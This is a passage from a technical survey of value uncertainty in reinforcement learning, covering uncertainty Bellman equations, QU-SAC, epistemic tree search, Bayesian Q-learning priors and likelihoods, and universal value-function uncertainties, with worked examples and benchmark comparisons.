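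The local term *u* is the total variance of the next value under the mean model, minus the variance within a single model, averaged over models. The total variance comes from both chance and uncertainty about which model is correct. Within a single model the transition probabilities are fixed, so the next value varies only by chance, and subtracting this variance leaves the part due to uncertainty about the model.

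In the earlier example, a door leads to one of two rooms, worth 0 and 10. If it always leads to the same room but the agent doesn't know which, the total variance is 25 and the variance within each model is zero, so *u* is 25. If the agent knows that the door leads to a random room each time, both variances are 25 and *u* is zero.

Like the original bound, the proof assumes that the agent never returns to a state within an episode and that its beliefs about transitions from different states are independent. Let *m* be the average value of the next state within one model.

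1. The variance of V(*s*) is γ² times the variance of *m*, which is E[*m*²] − (E[*m*])².
2. The square of an average equals the average of the squares minus the variance. Within each model, *m*² is therefore the average of V(*s′*)² minus the variance of V(*s′*).
3. The next state's value is independent of the transition that leads there, so E[*m*] is the average of V̄(*s′*) under the mean model. Its square is the average of V̄(*s′*)² minus the variance of V̄(*s′*).
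4. Subtract the expression in step 3 from the average of the one in step 2. The squares combine into the average of *U*(*s′*), and the remaining variances form *u*.

If the rewards are also unknown, the equation gains a term for the variance of the expected immediate reward.

### A local term below zero

At the start of the gate example, the mean model passes the first gate with probability 0.65, and the average value beyond it is 45. The total variance is 45² × 0.65 × 0.35, or 460.69. The average variance within the four models is 461.25, so *u* is −0.56. The value at the second gate is 40 or 50, with a variance of 25. The equation gives −0.56 + 0.65 × 25 = 15.69, which matches the table.

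The local term can be negative because it corrects an overestimate elsewhere in the equation. Passing the first gate is uncertain, so only 0.65 of the value at the second gate counts towards the value at the start. This scaling multiplies the variance by about 0.42, but the recursion multiplies it by 0.65.

The same correction fixes the earlier result for the three-state chain. When the policy takes the untried action *b* half the time, the original equation gives a standard deviation of 0.35 at s1. The exact local term at s2 is −0.25, which halves the variance coming from s3 and gives the correct standard deviation of 0.245.

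Zhou, Li and Wang (2019) had already tightened the original bound in *Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning via Estimated Uncertainty and Conservative Policy Optimization*. Their local term is the variance, across models, of the average next value, calculated with V̄. It is large only if the models assign different probabilities to the possible next states and those states differ in value. In the earlier example of an action tried 100 times with two possible next states, the original transition term could be as large as 8. If the mean values of the two states differ by 2, the new term is at most about 0.01.

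At the start of the gate example, this local term is 5.06 and the bound is 21.3. That is 36% above the true variance, or 17% above the true standard deviation. In general, the gap between the two local terms is

$$g(s)=\mathbb{E}_p\Big[\mathrm{Var}_{a,s'\sim\pi,p}\big[V(s')-\bar V(s')\big]\Big]$$

This gap is never negative, so the older bound is never too low. The bound is exact if the policy and all the plausible environments are deterministic, or if the values of the next states are known.

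### Five sampled environments

In small environments, Luis and colleagues sample five models from the agent's beliefs, compute each model's Q-function and estimate the local terms from the results. The agent then maximises its average estimated value plus one standard deviation. They compare this method with Zhou and colleagues' bound, the plain variance of the five Q-functions, and posterior sampling.

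The exact equation gave the lowest regret on Deep Sea grids at every size tested, over 1,000 episodes and five runs. All the optimistic methods learned faster than posterior sampling. The exact equation keeps its advantage over the older bound even though moves in Deep Sea are deterministic, because the agent's prior also allows moves with random outcomes, so its sampled environments contain chance.

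A second test used seven connected rooms, where 5% of moves go in an unintended direction. The rewards were 0.01 at the start, 0.1 in the leftmost room and 1 in the rightmost. The exact equation again had the lowest regret, although the agent can revisit states here, which breaks the assumptions of the proof.

These gains may not come from greater accuracy. The plain variance of the sampled Q-functions estimates the same quantity without the assumptions about revisits and independence. It did much worse in the seven rooms, which Luis and colleagues attribute to its larger estimates prolonging exploration. In Deep Sea, raising the coefficient on the standard deviation increased regret for every method. Part of the benefit may therefore come from a smaller bonus. The local terms may also help by being less sensitive to the number of sampled models. In Deep Sea, the exact method worked well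 with only two, while the plain variance improved as the number grew.

When the method's assumptions fail, negative local terms can produce a negative variance, so the agent raises any term below a chosen minimum to that minimum. The minimum was zero in the seven rooms and −0.05 in Deep Sea, where allowing slightly negative terms improved results. With a minimum of zero, the method gives an upper bound on the variance instead of its exact value, but in theory this bound is at least as tight as the older one.

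### From tables to neural networks

Zhou and colleagues built a deep reinforcement learning agent around their bound before the exact equation existed. An ensemble of networks predicts the next state, and one value network scores each prediction. The variance of these scores is the local uncertainty. The agent adds up this uncertainty backwards along imagined sequences of steps. It collects data with policies that favour uncertain actions, but limits changes to its main policy where its values are uncertain.

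On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, this agent scored 852 after 200,000 real steps, compared with 449 for the same agent without either use of uncertainty. The standard deviation across runs was 21 rather than 226, and training took about 12 hours rather than 10. In a longer version of the task, the agent scored 3,672, lower than the 7,965 scored by STEVE, another model-based method.

*Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions* introduced the first deep version of the exact equation. It trains one critic per model and a separate network, the U-net, to predict the variance. In one test, the agent had to swing a pendulum upright, with rewards only near the top and a penalty for applying force. The exact method beat the method based on the older bound over 75 episodes at all three noise levels tested. But an agent that simply averaged its critics, with no bonus for uncertainty, was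 a strong competitor. It was also a strong competitor on three simulated walking and running tasks, where the exact method's gains were modest.

### QU-SAC: one coefficient for seeking and avoiding

Luis and colleagues then developed Q-Uncertainty Soft Actor-Critic (QU-SAC), which can either seek or avoid uncertainty. It builds on soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm for continuous actions that encourages some randomness in the policy. Training repeats four steps:

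1. Train five networks on real data to predict the next state and reward.
2. Starting from real states, imagine short sequences of steps with each network separately. Train one critic on each network's data.
3. Train the U-net to predict the variance *U* by TD learning, with local uncertainties in place of rewards.
4. Adjust the policy to maximise

$$\bar Q(s,a)+\lambda\sqrt{U(s,a)}$$

along with the usual term for randomness. The coefficient λ is 1 for exploration and −1 for learning from a fixed dataset.

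QU-SAC uses the variance of the critics' predictions as the local uncertainty, instead of the exact local term. When Luis and colleagues estimated only the positive part of the exact term, the values were typically around 0.001, too small to train the U-net well, and required a lot of computation. The critics' predictions already reflect uncertainty about later steps, so passing their variance back counts the same uncertainty repeatedly. If that variance were the same at every step and γ were 0.99, the U-net would learn about 49 times the variance, or seven times the standard deviation. QU-SAC's variance estimate is thus deliberately loose, so its results are weak evidence about the benefit of an exact variance.

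The larger signal helped exploration. Luis and colleagues tested agents on six control tasks with rare rewards and a penalty for each action, using 500,000 steps and five runs. QU-SAC beat the alternatives on four tasks and had the best overall performance. On the pendulum swing-up task, agents that ignored uncertainty did not explore enough to find the reward, and agents that used the critics' variance directly succeeded in only some runs.

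The experiments on fixed data used 12 datasets from three simulated robots. Each method ran once with one critic per model and once with two, using the lower of the two estimates. Taking the lower estimate is a second form of pessimism that needs no measure of uncertainty. The table gives average scores. MOPO, an earlier method, penalises actions more when its models predict a noisier next state.

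| Method | One critic per model | Two critics per model |
|---|---|---|
| MOPO | 52.1 | 66.8 |
| Average of critics, no penalty | 48.8 | 70.7 |
| Penalty from the critics' variance | 55.8 | 72.7 |
| QU-SAC | 70.4 | 70.2 |

With one critic per model, QU-SAC clearly outscored the plain variance penalty, but about 85% of its lead came from Hopper, a one-legged robot. Across the four Hopper datasets, QU-SAC averaged 85.5 and the variance penalty averaged 48.1. On HalfCheetah, QU-SAC averaged slightly less than the penalty, 56.2 against 58.9.

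With two critics, the advantage disappeared, and even the average without a penalty scored slightly higher. Luis and colleagues think QU-SAC's large uncertainty estimates made it too cautious once it had a second source of pessimism, and a smaller λ would help. CBOP, the strongest published method in their comparison, averaged 79.3.

### Passing variance up a search tree

An agent can also use a model to search ahead before each action. In Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind AlphaZero, the agent builds a tree of possible futures. It repeatedly follows promising actions down the tree, adds a new state at the end and uses a value network to estimate that state's value. It then passes this estimate back up to every action on the path. Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search, developed by Oren and colleagues, passes up a variance along with the value.

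The variance at a new state comes from an uncertainty head trained with the uncertainty Bellman equation. Each step up the tree multiplies the variance by γ² and adds the variance of the reward estimate:

$$\mathrm{Var}[\nu(s,a)]=\mathrm{Var}[\hat R(s,a)]+\gamma^2\,\mathrm{Var}[\nu(s',a')]$$

ν is the return estimated on one pass through the tree. The search estimates an action's value by averaging ν over its *n* passes, and its uncertainty by averaging the standard deviations:

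$$\sigma(s,a)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[\nu_i(s,a)]}$$

Suppose four passes each have a standard deviation of 1. If their errors were independent, their average would have a standard deviation of 0.5. But every pass uses the same value network, so they may all share the same error, and their average would then have a standard deviation of 1. Using the mean of the four standard deviations avoids underestimating the uncertainty in either case.

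The agent then searches for actions for which the value plus β times σ is high. Ordinary tree search has a bonus for actions it has rarely examined, but that bonus shrinks with more computation. More searching does not by itself reduce σ, because σ reflects what the networks have learned from real experience.

AlphaZero's value estimates can be uncertain even though the agent knows the rules of chess. The rules determine the value of every position under perfect play, but no computer can search every game to the end, so the agent searches some moves ahead and then relies on a value network trained on the positions it has met. The network's estimates are less reliable in unfamiliar positions. Under the definition in QU-SAC's theory, this agent has no value uncertainty, because only one model of the environment remains plausible. Oren and colleagues instead consider which values are consistent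 with the network's training data.

### Search in Deep Sea and in program-writing

On the 40-by-40 Deep Sea grid, the uncertainty search sped up MuZero about as much as AlphaZero. Successful MuZero runs took about 14,300 steps with it and 29,900 without it. However, the MuZero agents used the true environment to track the real state during the search so that they could look up exact visit counts.

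A third version did not have this help. It learned to predict positions in the grid and used RND error to detect unfamiliar ones. It found the goal in 95% of runs with epistemic search, after 15,200 steps on average, and in 85% of runs without it, after 22,500 steps. Epistemic search also solved a 50-by-50 grid with random rewards. The reward averaged 1 in the bottom right corner and 0 in the bottom left, so the agent had to try both corners repeatedly to tell them apart.

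Oren and colleagues also trained AlphaZero to write programs in Subleq, a language whose only instruction subtracts one number in memory from another and jumps to a given address if the result is zero or less. The agent writes a program one number at a time, choosing from 16 possibilities, and receives a reward only when the program passes every test.

A program that negates positive numbers is two numbers long, so there are 256 candidates. The shortest known program that copies the input to the output is six numbers long, which gives about 17 million candidates. Across 15 runs on this harder task, agents with epistemic search found a correct program with far fewer samples than plain AlphaZero.

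The novelty measure also affected the results. One version counted how often the agent had seen the complete state, including the program written so far. Another counted only the example's input and output before and after the program ran, so it ignored changes to the program that had no visible effect. The second version succeeded much earlier, so some of the improvement came from the designers' knowledge of what matters in a program. On MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, the agent that counted complete states did about as well as plain AlphaZero.

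### When every model is wrong

Model-based uncertainty covers only the models the agent can represent, which is its main weakness. If none of them matches the environment, more data can make their predictions converge on a wrong answer.

Suppose a reward equals *x*², but every model fits a straight line. With unlimited data spread evenly between 0 and 1, all the models converge on *x* − 1/6, which predicts 0.83 instead of 1 at *x* = 1. If the agent stays there forever with a discount factor of 0.99, its value estimate is about 17 too low. The exact variance is still zero because all the models make the same predictions.

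Zhou and colleagues criticize visit counts for a version of this problem. A count-based uncertainty estimate falls as data accumulate, even if the model is too simple for the environment and still predicts poorly. They argue that uncertainty should depend on the model as well as the amount of data. Their ensemble's estimate depends on both, but it can still miss an error that all the members share.

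Flexible neural networks reduce the problem because they can represent many more environments than linear models. But their predictions can agree without good evidence. In the pendulum task, larger ensembles sometimes did worse, and the proposed explanation is that most members predicted values near zero before the agent had found a reward. Initializing the networks with more widely spread weights helped.

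A more direct safeguard is to compare predicted values with real returns. Zhou and colleagues did this in two simple environments by dividing each value error by its estimated standard deviation. After enough training, the ratios roughly followed the bell curve that accurate estimates should produce. An agent restricted to a fixed dataset cannot run this check on a new policy, because it has no real returns from that policy.

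## Bayesian Q-learning: testing the assumptions behind the posterior

Bayesian Q-learning applies Bayes' rule to the weights θ of the value network, without using a model of the environment. The agent starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the weights before it sees any data. The likelihood gives the probability of the data under each setting of the weights. Multiplying the two and rescaling gives the posterior, and the spread of the values under the posterior is the agent's value uncertainty.

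Bayes' rule needs observed data. A network learning to recognise animals has such data because each photograph comes with a label. A Q-learning agent observes a reward and a next state but never the value of an action, so it fills in the rest of the TD target with its own estimate.

### The usual likelihood

Most Bayesian versions of DQN treat the TD target as a measurement of the value with independent Gaussian noise:

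$$p(D\mid\theta)\propto\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{D}\big(r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_{\theta^-}(s',a')-Q_\theta(s,a)\big)^2\Big)$$

θ⁻ is an older copy of the weights, and σ is the assumed size of the noise. The choice is convenient because the most likely weights are those that minimise DQN's usual squared error. There is also an old theoretical argument for it. A return is the sum of many rewards, and sums of many independent random numbers tend to follow a bell curve. *Priors Matter* (van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan, 2025) lists reasons why this fails in typical benchmarks: most rewards are zero, episodes end, and successive rewards depend on each other. Even if two successive values had bell-shaped distributions, their difference might not, because both values include the same future rewards.

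Using one σ for every state can make the agent too unsure of some values and too sure of others. Suppose σ and the prior standard deviation of each value are both 1. In a deterministic environment, one try reveals an action's reward and next state, so an agent that already knows the next state's value then knows the action's value exactly. But the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.71 after one try, and still 0.1 after 99. For the door that leads at random to a room worth 0 or a room worth 10, the targets have a standard deviation of 5, so their average is typically off by 0.5 after 100 tries, but the formula again gives about 0.1.

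The likelihood also changes during training. In *Bayesian learning of the optimal action-value function in a Markov decision process*, Guo, Ho and Singh (2025) point out that each update of θ⁻ changes the targets, so the same transitions then give a different posterior. The formula also treats the older estimate as a known number, although that estimate was uncertain too. Guo and colleagues conclude that the posterior may converge to the wrong values or not converge at all.

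### A posterior over backups

Fellows, Hartikainen and Whiteson (2021), in *Bayesian Bellman Operators*, argue that TD targets are valid data about a different quantity. Hold a value network Q_ω fixed for a moment. Its Bellman backup is the average TD target that it produces:

$$\mathcal{B}[Q_\omega](s,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[r+\gamma Q_\omega(s',a')\big]$$

The agent does not know this average because it does not know the average reward or the transition probabilities. But each observed r + γQ_ω(*s′*, *a′*) is a noisy sample of it, with zero-mean error. The agent can use these samples and Bayes' rule to infer a posterior over the backup, which explicitly depends on ω. It then looks for an ω at which Q_ω equals the posterior mean of the backup. At that ω, the network satisfies the Bellman equation as far as the agent can tell from its data.

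By the consistency theorem, the posterior concentrates on a single function as the number of samples grows without limit. If the model can represent the true distribution of the samples, this function is the true backup. Otherwise, it is the closest fit the model allows. The theorem assumes bounded values, a bounded set of possible weights, a unique best fit, and states drawn from a stable distribution. An exploring agent breaks the last assumption because its policy keeps changing.

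The theorem guarantees which value the posterior converges to, but not that its width is right along the way. With a Gaussian likelihood, the best fit minimises the squared error whatever the true noise distribution, so in the door example the posterior still concentrates on the correct average of 5. After 100 tries, however, the posterior is five times too narrow, and the agent relies on its width to explore.

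The theory also gives a Bayesian reason for using slowly updated target networks in deep agents. Q_ω corresponds to the target network and a sample from the posterior to the current critic. Fellows and colleagues used this to build an ensemble agent that extends Bootstrapped DQN with prior functions to continuous actions. They tested it on two control tasks with rare rewards and a penalty for every action. The agent succeeded in all five runs of both tasks, while soft actor-critic consistently failed and a version of it adapted to explore more succeeded in one run out of five.

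A variant without target networks also failed on both tasks. Fellows and colleagues regard this variant as the result of placing the posterior directly over values. But target networks also stabilise non-Bayesian DQN, so removing them could have caused the failure regardless of what the posterior was placed over.

Because real agents have limited data, Van der Vaart, Spaan and Yorke-Smith (2024) study in *Epistemic Bellman Operators* what happens when an agent repeatedly infers a distribution over values from a distribution over targets, then copies the result into the targets. They prove that, for a fixed dataset, this process converges to the same distribution wherever it starts. The proof requires the error added at each backup to be independent of the target values.

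Convergence does not make the distribution correct. Suppose the only action in a state leads back to the same state, the discount factor is 0.9, and the agent's estimate of the average reward has a standard deviation of 1. The value is ten times the average reward, so its standard deviation is 10. The repeated process adds a new independent error at each backup, so its variance *v* satisfies

$$v=1+0.9^2v$$

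This gives a variance of about 5.3 and a standard deviation of 2.3. The process treats one unknown reward as a new unknown each time the agent returns to the state. Randomised least-squares value iteration avoids this by keeping the same noise for each stored transition throughout the calculation.

### One network and a width for every weight

Epistemic Value Estimation, the method that Schmitt and colleagues developed, represents the posterior with a single network and a standard deviation for each of its weights. Their Q-learning version works as follows:

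1. Treat the network's output as the centre of a Gaussian distribution of returns with a fixed variance. To get a return to learn from, add the observed reward to a discounted return sampled from the network's own prediction at the next state.
2. Approximate the posterior over all the weights by a Gaussian centred on the trained weights. The variance of weight *i* is 1/(*nF_i*), where *n* is the number of steps observed and *F_i* is the average squared gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to that weight. A large *F_i* means that the data constrain the weight tightly.
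3. Before each episode, draw a set of weights and take the action they value most until the episode ends.

Step 2 relies on the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, which gives conditions under which a posterior approaches this Gaussian shape as data accumulate. Neural networks do not fully meet those conditions. Step 2 also ignores correlations between weights, because the full matrix for a network with a million weights would have a trillion entries.

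With a table of values, each weight is the value of one state-action pair. If the noise variance is 1, as the model assumes, *F_i* is the share of steps that the agent spent on that pair. The standard deviation is then 1/√visits, the familiar count-based measure of one-step uncertainty. If the returns are noisier than the model assumes, the practical algorithm measures larger gradients and makes the posterior narrower, when it should be wider. Schmitt and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed variance is a crude model of returns. They also add simulated noise with a tuned variance, and a large variance can hide this narrowing.

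Information about later steps enters through the TD targets, which the agent also computes with sampled weights. When Schmitt and colleagues used the trained weights for the targets instead, exploration became much worse. One likely reason is that the maximum of several sampled values is usually higher than the maximum of their averages. If two untried actions have independent values with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the larger sample averages 0.56. This makes the agent optimistic about states that lead to unfamiliar actions.

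Schmitt and colleagues' agent reached the reward in more than 70% of 10,000 episodes on a 30-by-30 Deep Sea grid, over 30 runs, while DQN failed to find it. They also compared their agent with Bootstrapped DQN on 62 exploration tasks, including Deep Sea, a version of Deep Sea with randomness, and the pole swing-up task. Their agent scored about the same as a Bootstrapped DQN ensemble of 20 networks with prior functions, but had a twentieth of the parameters.

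They also found that, after 100 episodes of random actions in Deep Sea, the estimated standard deviation of the values was lower in states the agent had visited more often. This is a reasonable check that the estimates reflect novelty, but it does not test whether they match the errors in the values.

The method worked much worse with rectified linear units (ReLUs), a common type of unit that outputs zero for all negative inputs. A weight feeding into an inactive unit has no gradient, so *F_i* can be close to zero, and the formula then treats the weight as almost unknown. Schmitt and colleagues instead used leaky ReLUs, which have a small slope for negative inputs.

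### Testing the noise

Van der Vaart and colleagues, in *Priors Matter*, tested whether TD errors follow a Gaussian distribution. They trained ordinary Q-learning agents for 50 million steps in each of 19 small environments and collected 8,192 TD errors from each agent. After rescaling the errors to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, they measured the largest gap between their cumulative distribution and that of a standard Gaussian. They repeated the experiment ten times.

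The gap was statistically significant at the 5% level in every environment. The errors also did not match a second distribution with heavier tails, which is called logistic in the main text and Laplace in the appendix.

With so many errors, a gap of about one percentage point is enough to reject a normal distribution, so rejection alone is little evidence that the assumption is badly wrong. A bigger problem is that the distribution's shape differed so much between environments, even after rescaling, that no single noise model would fit them all. In Breakout, the distribution also changed during training.

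The test pools errors from many states. If the errors in each state were Gaussian but their variance differed between states, the pooled errors would still have heavy tails. *Generalized Gaussian Temporal Difference Error for Uncertainty-aware Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also found heavier tails later in training and makes a similar distinction between pooled errors and errors in a given state. The results therefore count against using one σ for all states but do not rule out a Gaussian whose variance depends on the state.

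### A narrower posterior scores higher

Van der Vaart and colleagues then tested how the width of the posterior affects performance. They raised the posterior to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescaled it. For a Gaussian, this multiplies the variance by T, so a temperature of 0.1 reduces the standard deviation to 32% of its original size. At T = 0, only the most probable weights remain. If the prior and likelihood are right, T = 1 should in theory give the best predictions on average.

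Their agent keeps ten sets of weights and moves each one through the posterior with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which takes random steps that visit weights in proportion to their probability. The agent follows one set for many steps before choosing another. They tuned the agent on a simplified version of Breakout at T = 1, then ran it on that game and three others at five temperatures from 0 to 1, with 50 runs each.

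Lower temperatures gave higher scores, even on the game used for tuning. Researchers had already found this "cold posterior effect" in networks trained on labelled data. It was more surprising in Deep Sea, where too little uncertainty should stop the agent from exploring. Across 40 runs there, an ensemble at T = 0 did better than samples from the full posterior. The ensemble could still explore because networks that start from different weights can reach different solutions.

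One possible cause is the prior. Most Bayesian agents use a Gaussian prior over the weights, which acts as a penalty on large weights. Van der Vaart and colleagues examined networks trained in 18 environments and found that extreme weights were more common than they would be under a Gaussian. A Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, fitted much better. They compared three priors over 30 runs per game.

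| Prior | How they chose it | Result at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Tuned on Breakout | Worse than the same agent at T = 0 |
| Laplace | Same standard deviation as the Gaussian, with no retuning | Significantly better than the Gaussian |
| Learned | Fitted to each layer's weights in agents trained on other environments | Better again, and almost level with T = 0 on Space Invaders, Freeway and Asterix |

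The paper presents these gains as learning curves rather than percentages. The priors made little difference at T = 0, so in three of the four games the best prior only raised the full posterior to roughly the level of an ensemble of single best fits. Modelling the extra uncertainty therefore still had no clear benefit in those games.

Changing the likelihood was less successful. Van der Vaart and colleagues fitted a noise model to the TD errors of a fully trained agent in each game, so the model relied on information that a new agent would not have. With this model and the learned prior, T = 1 beat T = 0 on three games, but the agent learned nothing on Asterix. At both temperatures, the agent also did much worse than with the same prior and the usual Gaussian likelihood.

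A likelihood also serves as the training loss, and a sharply peaked one makes training difficult, especially early on when errors are large. The new likelihood may have damaged training more at T = 0 than at T = 1, so the improvement of T = 1 relative to T = 0 is weak evidence that the wrong likelihood causes the cold posterior effect.

### The posterior as a degree of belief

If an agent's beliefs are well calibrated, true values fall within its 90% intervals 90% of the time. Choosing the width of the posterior to get high scores doesn't ensure this. Van der Vaart and colleagues set σ to 0.56 for the simplified Atari games and 0.1 for Deep Sea, whose outcomes have no noise. With a weak prior and the same amount of data, the smaller σ makes the posterior 5.6 times narrower.

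Lowering the temperature shrinks all the standard deviations by about the same factor, so the agent can still use them to compare the uncertainty of two values, but not to apply a fixed limit. A standard deviation of 3 at T = 1 exceeds a limit of 2, but at T = 0.1 it shrinks to 0.95 and falls below the limit. Developers would need to compare the standard deviations with actual value errors before using such a limit. Even comparisons between actions can be wrong when the noise varies, because the agent would assign the same standard deviation to the random door and to an action with a fixed outcome after trying each equally often.

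However, a narrower posterior can score higher even when the agent's beliefs are correct. In the earlier example of two actions with mean values of 10 and 9, Thompson sampling chooses the second action 38% of the time, for an average reward of 9.6, while an agent that always chooses the first gets 10. Exploration increases total reward only if the agent has enough time left to use what it learns. This could explain part of the effect in games that need little exploration, but it is a less natural explanation for Deep Sea.

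Correct beliefs also do not guarantee good exploration. *Bayesian Exploration Networks* (Fellows, Kaplowitz and colleagues, 2023) proves that existing model-free Bayesian methods can be arbitrarily far from the best policy for an agent's own beliefs, because they do not fully account for what the agent will learn later. In the tiger problem, an agent must open one of two doors, knowing that a tiger is behind one of them, and it can listen first at a small penalty. Each hypothesis that a Thompson sampling agent draws puts the tiger behind a definite door, so listening appears to have no benefit.

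The agent developed by Fellows, Kaplowitz and colleagues learns values that depend on its whole history of observations, so it can take into account that gathering information may be worth giving up some reward. It solved a larger version of the problem, set as a search and rescue task. Idealised versions of Bootstrapped DQN with prior functions and the earlier agent based on Bayesian Bellman Operators both failed.

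### Bayes' rule without the TD loss

Guo and colleagues build the likelihood from the Bellman equation itself. In a deterministic environment without discounting, each state and action the agent has tried gives one equation:

$$Q_\theta(s,a)-\max_{a'}Q_\theta(s',a')=r$$

The same weights appear on both sides of each equation, so there is no older copy to update. The posterior is the prior restricted to value functions that satisfy every equation seen so far. The remaining uncertainty is about what those equations don't determine, and observing a known transition again doesn't change the posterior. *Bayesian learning for the stochastic shortest path problem* (2026) makes the same argument against TD likelihoods, whose use of point estimates changes the definition of the posterior.

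Suppose an agent in a room can wait, which keeps it there, or leave, which ends the episode. Each action gives a reward of −1. So far the agent has only tried waiting. By the Bellman equation, waiting is worth 1 less than the better of the two actions, so leaving must be better by exactly 1. The agent can infer this before it tries leaving, but it cannot yet determine either value. Once it leaves, it can determine that waiting is worth −2 and leaving is worth −1.

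Value functions that satisfy the equations exactly are difficult to sample because they form a thin surface in a high-dimensional space. Guo and colleagues therefore allow an error of typical size ε in each equation. They keep a population of candidate value functions, reweight and move them as data arrive, and make ε as small as they can while the sampler still works.

If ε stays too large, the agent can prefer the wrong action even after exploring everything. Suppose one route pays 1 and then 0, while another pays 0 and then 1.5. The prior for each value has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For a route that pays *r*₁ and then *r*₂, the posterior mean of its value is

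$$\frac{(1+\varepsilon^2)\,r_1+r_2}{\varepsilon^4+3\varepsilon^2+1}$$

At ε = 1, the two routes have means of 0.4 and 0.3, and a Thompson sampling agent takes the worse one 54% of the time. At ε = 0.1, it does so only 0.8% of the time. The prior pulls every estimate towards zero, and it shrinks the estimated value of the later reward more because that reward reaches the start through two estimates instead of one.

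On a 10-by-10 Deep Sea grid, the method had much lower regret than Bootstrapped DQN and posterior sampling over environments, and it settled on the best policy after about 200 episodes, averaged over three runs. On grids up to 40 by 40, its learning time grew as about *N*^3.4, compared with *N*^6.8 for posterior sampling. Doubling the grid's side length *N* would multiply the learning time by about 11 for the new method and 111 for posterior sampling.

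Part of this advantage probably comes from built-in knowledge. Guo and colleagues' agent assumes that trying an action once reveals where it leads, whereas posterior sampling has to learn transition probabilities. To help posterior sampling, Guo and colleagues counted each of its observations ten times. The growth rate is no better than the *N*³ that Osband and colleagues found for Bootstrapped DQN with prior functions, though the two experiments defined success differently.

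The method needs a separate parameter for every state and action. Each update goes through all the data, so the total computation grows with the square of the running time. For grids of 20 rows or more, Guo and colleagues used 100 candidates and turned off part of the automatic adjustment of ε. They leave neural networks to future work.

Random transitions cause another difficulty, because the Bellman equation then uses the average value over all possible next states. If the agent uses only the next state it observed, its expected squared error is the squared error in the Bellman equation plus the variance of the target. In the random door example, the correct values give an expected squared error of 25, while a value function that wrongly assigns 5 to both rooms and to the door gives an error of zero at the door. The likelihood therefore favours value functions that assign similar values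 to the possible next states.

*A Provably Efficient Model-Free Posterior Sampling Method for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Dann, Mohri and colleagues, 2022) corrects this by holding the next step's values fixed and dividing the likelihood by its average over alternative values for the current step. All the alternatives share the same target variance, so that variance in effect cancels. With a prior that favours high values at the start, the method has a worst-case regret bound that applies well beyond small tabular problems. But Dann and colleagues know of no provably efficient way to sample from the resulting posterior.

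## Universal value-function uncertainties: one network in place of an ensemble

Ensembles with separate TD targets pass uncertainty about later steps back to earlier ones, but every member is another network to train. RND needs only one trained network and one frozen one, but its error depends only on the current observation. Universal value-function uncertainties (UVU), which Zanger and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2026, keeps RND's pair of networks but trains the unfrozen one by TD learning, so the error depends on what the policy will encounter later.

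### A reward with a known value function

An agent normally observes rewards and has to work out the value function. UVU starts from a value function and works out the reward. Take a network *g* with random weights and treat it as if it were the Q-function of the policy. By the Bellman equation, the reward at each step must then be the value now minus the discounted value one step later:

$$r_g = g(s,a)-\gamma\,g(s',a')$$

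Another network, *u*, tries to learn the value function of this synthetic reward from the agent's data. Since the right answer is *g*, the agent can measure how far *u* is from it, which it cannot do with real values. The method has five steps:

1. Create *g* with random weights and freeze it. Create *u* with the same design and different random weights.
2. Take a stored transition from *s* to *s′* under action *a*. Choose the next action *a′* with the policy under evaluation, which need not be the one that collected the data.
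3. Calculate the synthetic reward. The real reward plays no part.
4. Train *u*(*s*, *a*) towards the TD target *r_g* + γ*u*(*s′*, *a′*).
5. After training, use the squared error (*u* − *g*)² as the measure of uncertainty at any state and action.

Both networks also receive an encoding *z* of the policy, such as the goal it pursues. The method is called universal because this input lets one pair of networks cover a whole family of policies. The agent can then compare the policies' uncertainty from the same state.

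To see how uncertainty moves backwards, write *e* for the error *u* − *g*. The gap between the TD target and the current estimate is

$$r_g+\gamma\,u(s',a')-u(s,a)=\gamma\,e(s',a')-e(s,a)$$

Training *u* on the synthetic reward therefore amounts to TD learning on the error, with a reward of zero at every step. If the data cover everything the policy will do, the only consistent solution is an error of zero, and *u* recovers *g*. If the policy takes an action that is missing from the data, nothing corrects *u* for that action, and its arbitrary initial value enters the TD targets for earlier steps.

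### The chain, once for each policy

In the three-state chain, the dataset contains only action *a*, and the discount factor is again 0.7. Suppose the second and third columns of this table give the random starting values of *g* and *u*. The last two columns show *u* after training for two policies.

| State and action | *g* | *u* at the start | *u*, policy takes *a* in s3 | *u*, policy takes *b* in s3 |
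|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1, *a* | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| s2, *a* | −0.4 | 0.3 | −0.4 | −1.1 |
| s3, *a* | 1.0 | −0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| s3, *b* | 0.8 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

For the policy that always takes *a*, we can work backward from the end of the chain. The episode stops after s3, so the synthetic reward there is 1.0 and *u* moves to 1.0. In s2 the reward is −0.4 − 0.7 × 1.0 = −1.1, and the TD target is −1.1 + 0.7 × 1.0 = −0.4. In s1 the reward is 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.78, and the target is 0.78 − 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.5. Once *u* reaches these targets, it equals *g* along the policy's path.

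For the policy that takes *b* in s3, the reward in s2 is −0.4 − 0.7 × 0.8 = −0.96. The dataset has no example of *b*, so *u* still gives −0.2 for it, and the target in s2 is −0.96 − 0.7 × 0.2 = −1.1. In s1 the target is 0.78 − 0.7 × 1.1 = 0.01. The errors are −1 for *b* in s3, −0.7 in s2 and −0.49 in s1. Their sizes match the true standard deviations for this chain because the chosen starting values differ by 1 at *b*. Other random values would give larger or smaller errors, so a practical version has to average over many of them.

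UVU averages signed errors, so it also gives the right answer for a policy that takes *b* half the time. The error in s2 is then 0.7 times the average of 0 and −1, or −0.35, and the error in s1 is −0.245. The uncertainty Bellman equation gave 0.35 at s1 for this policy because it averages variances.

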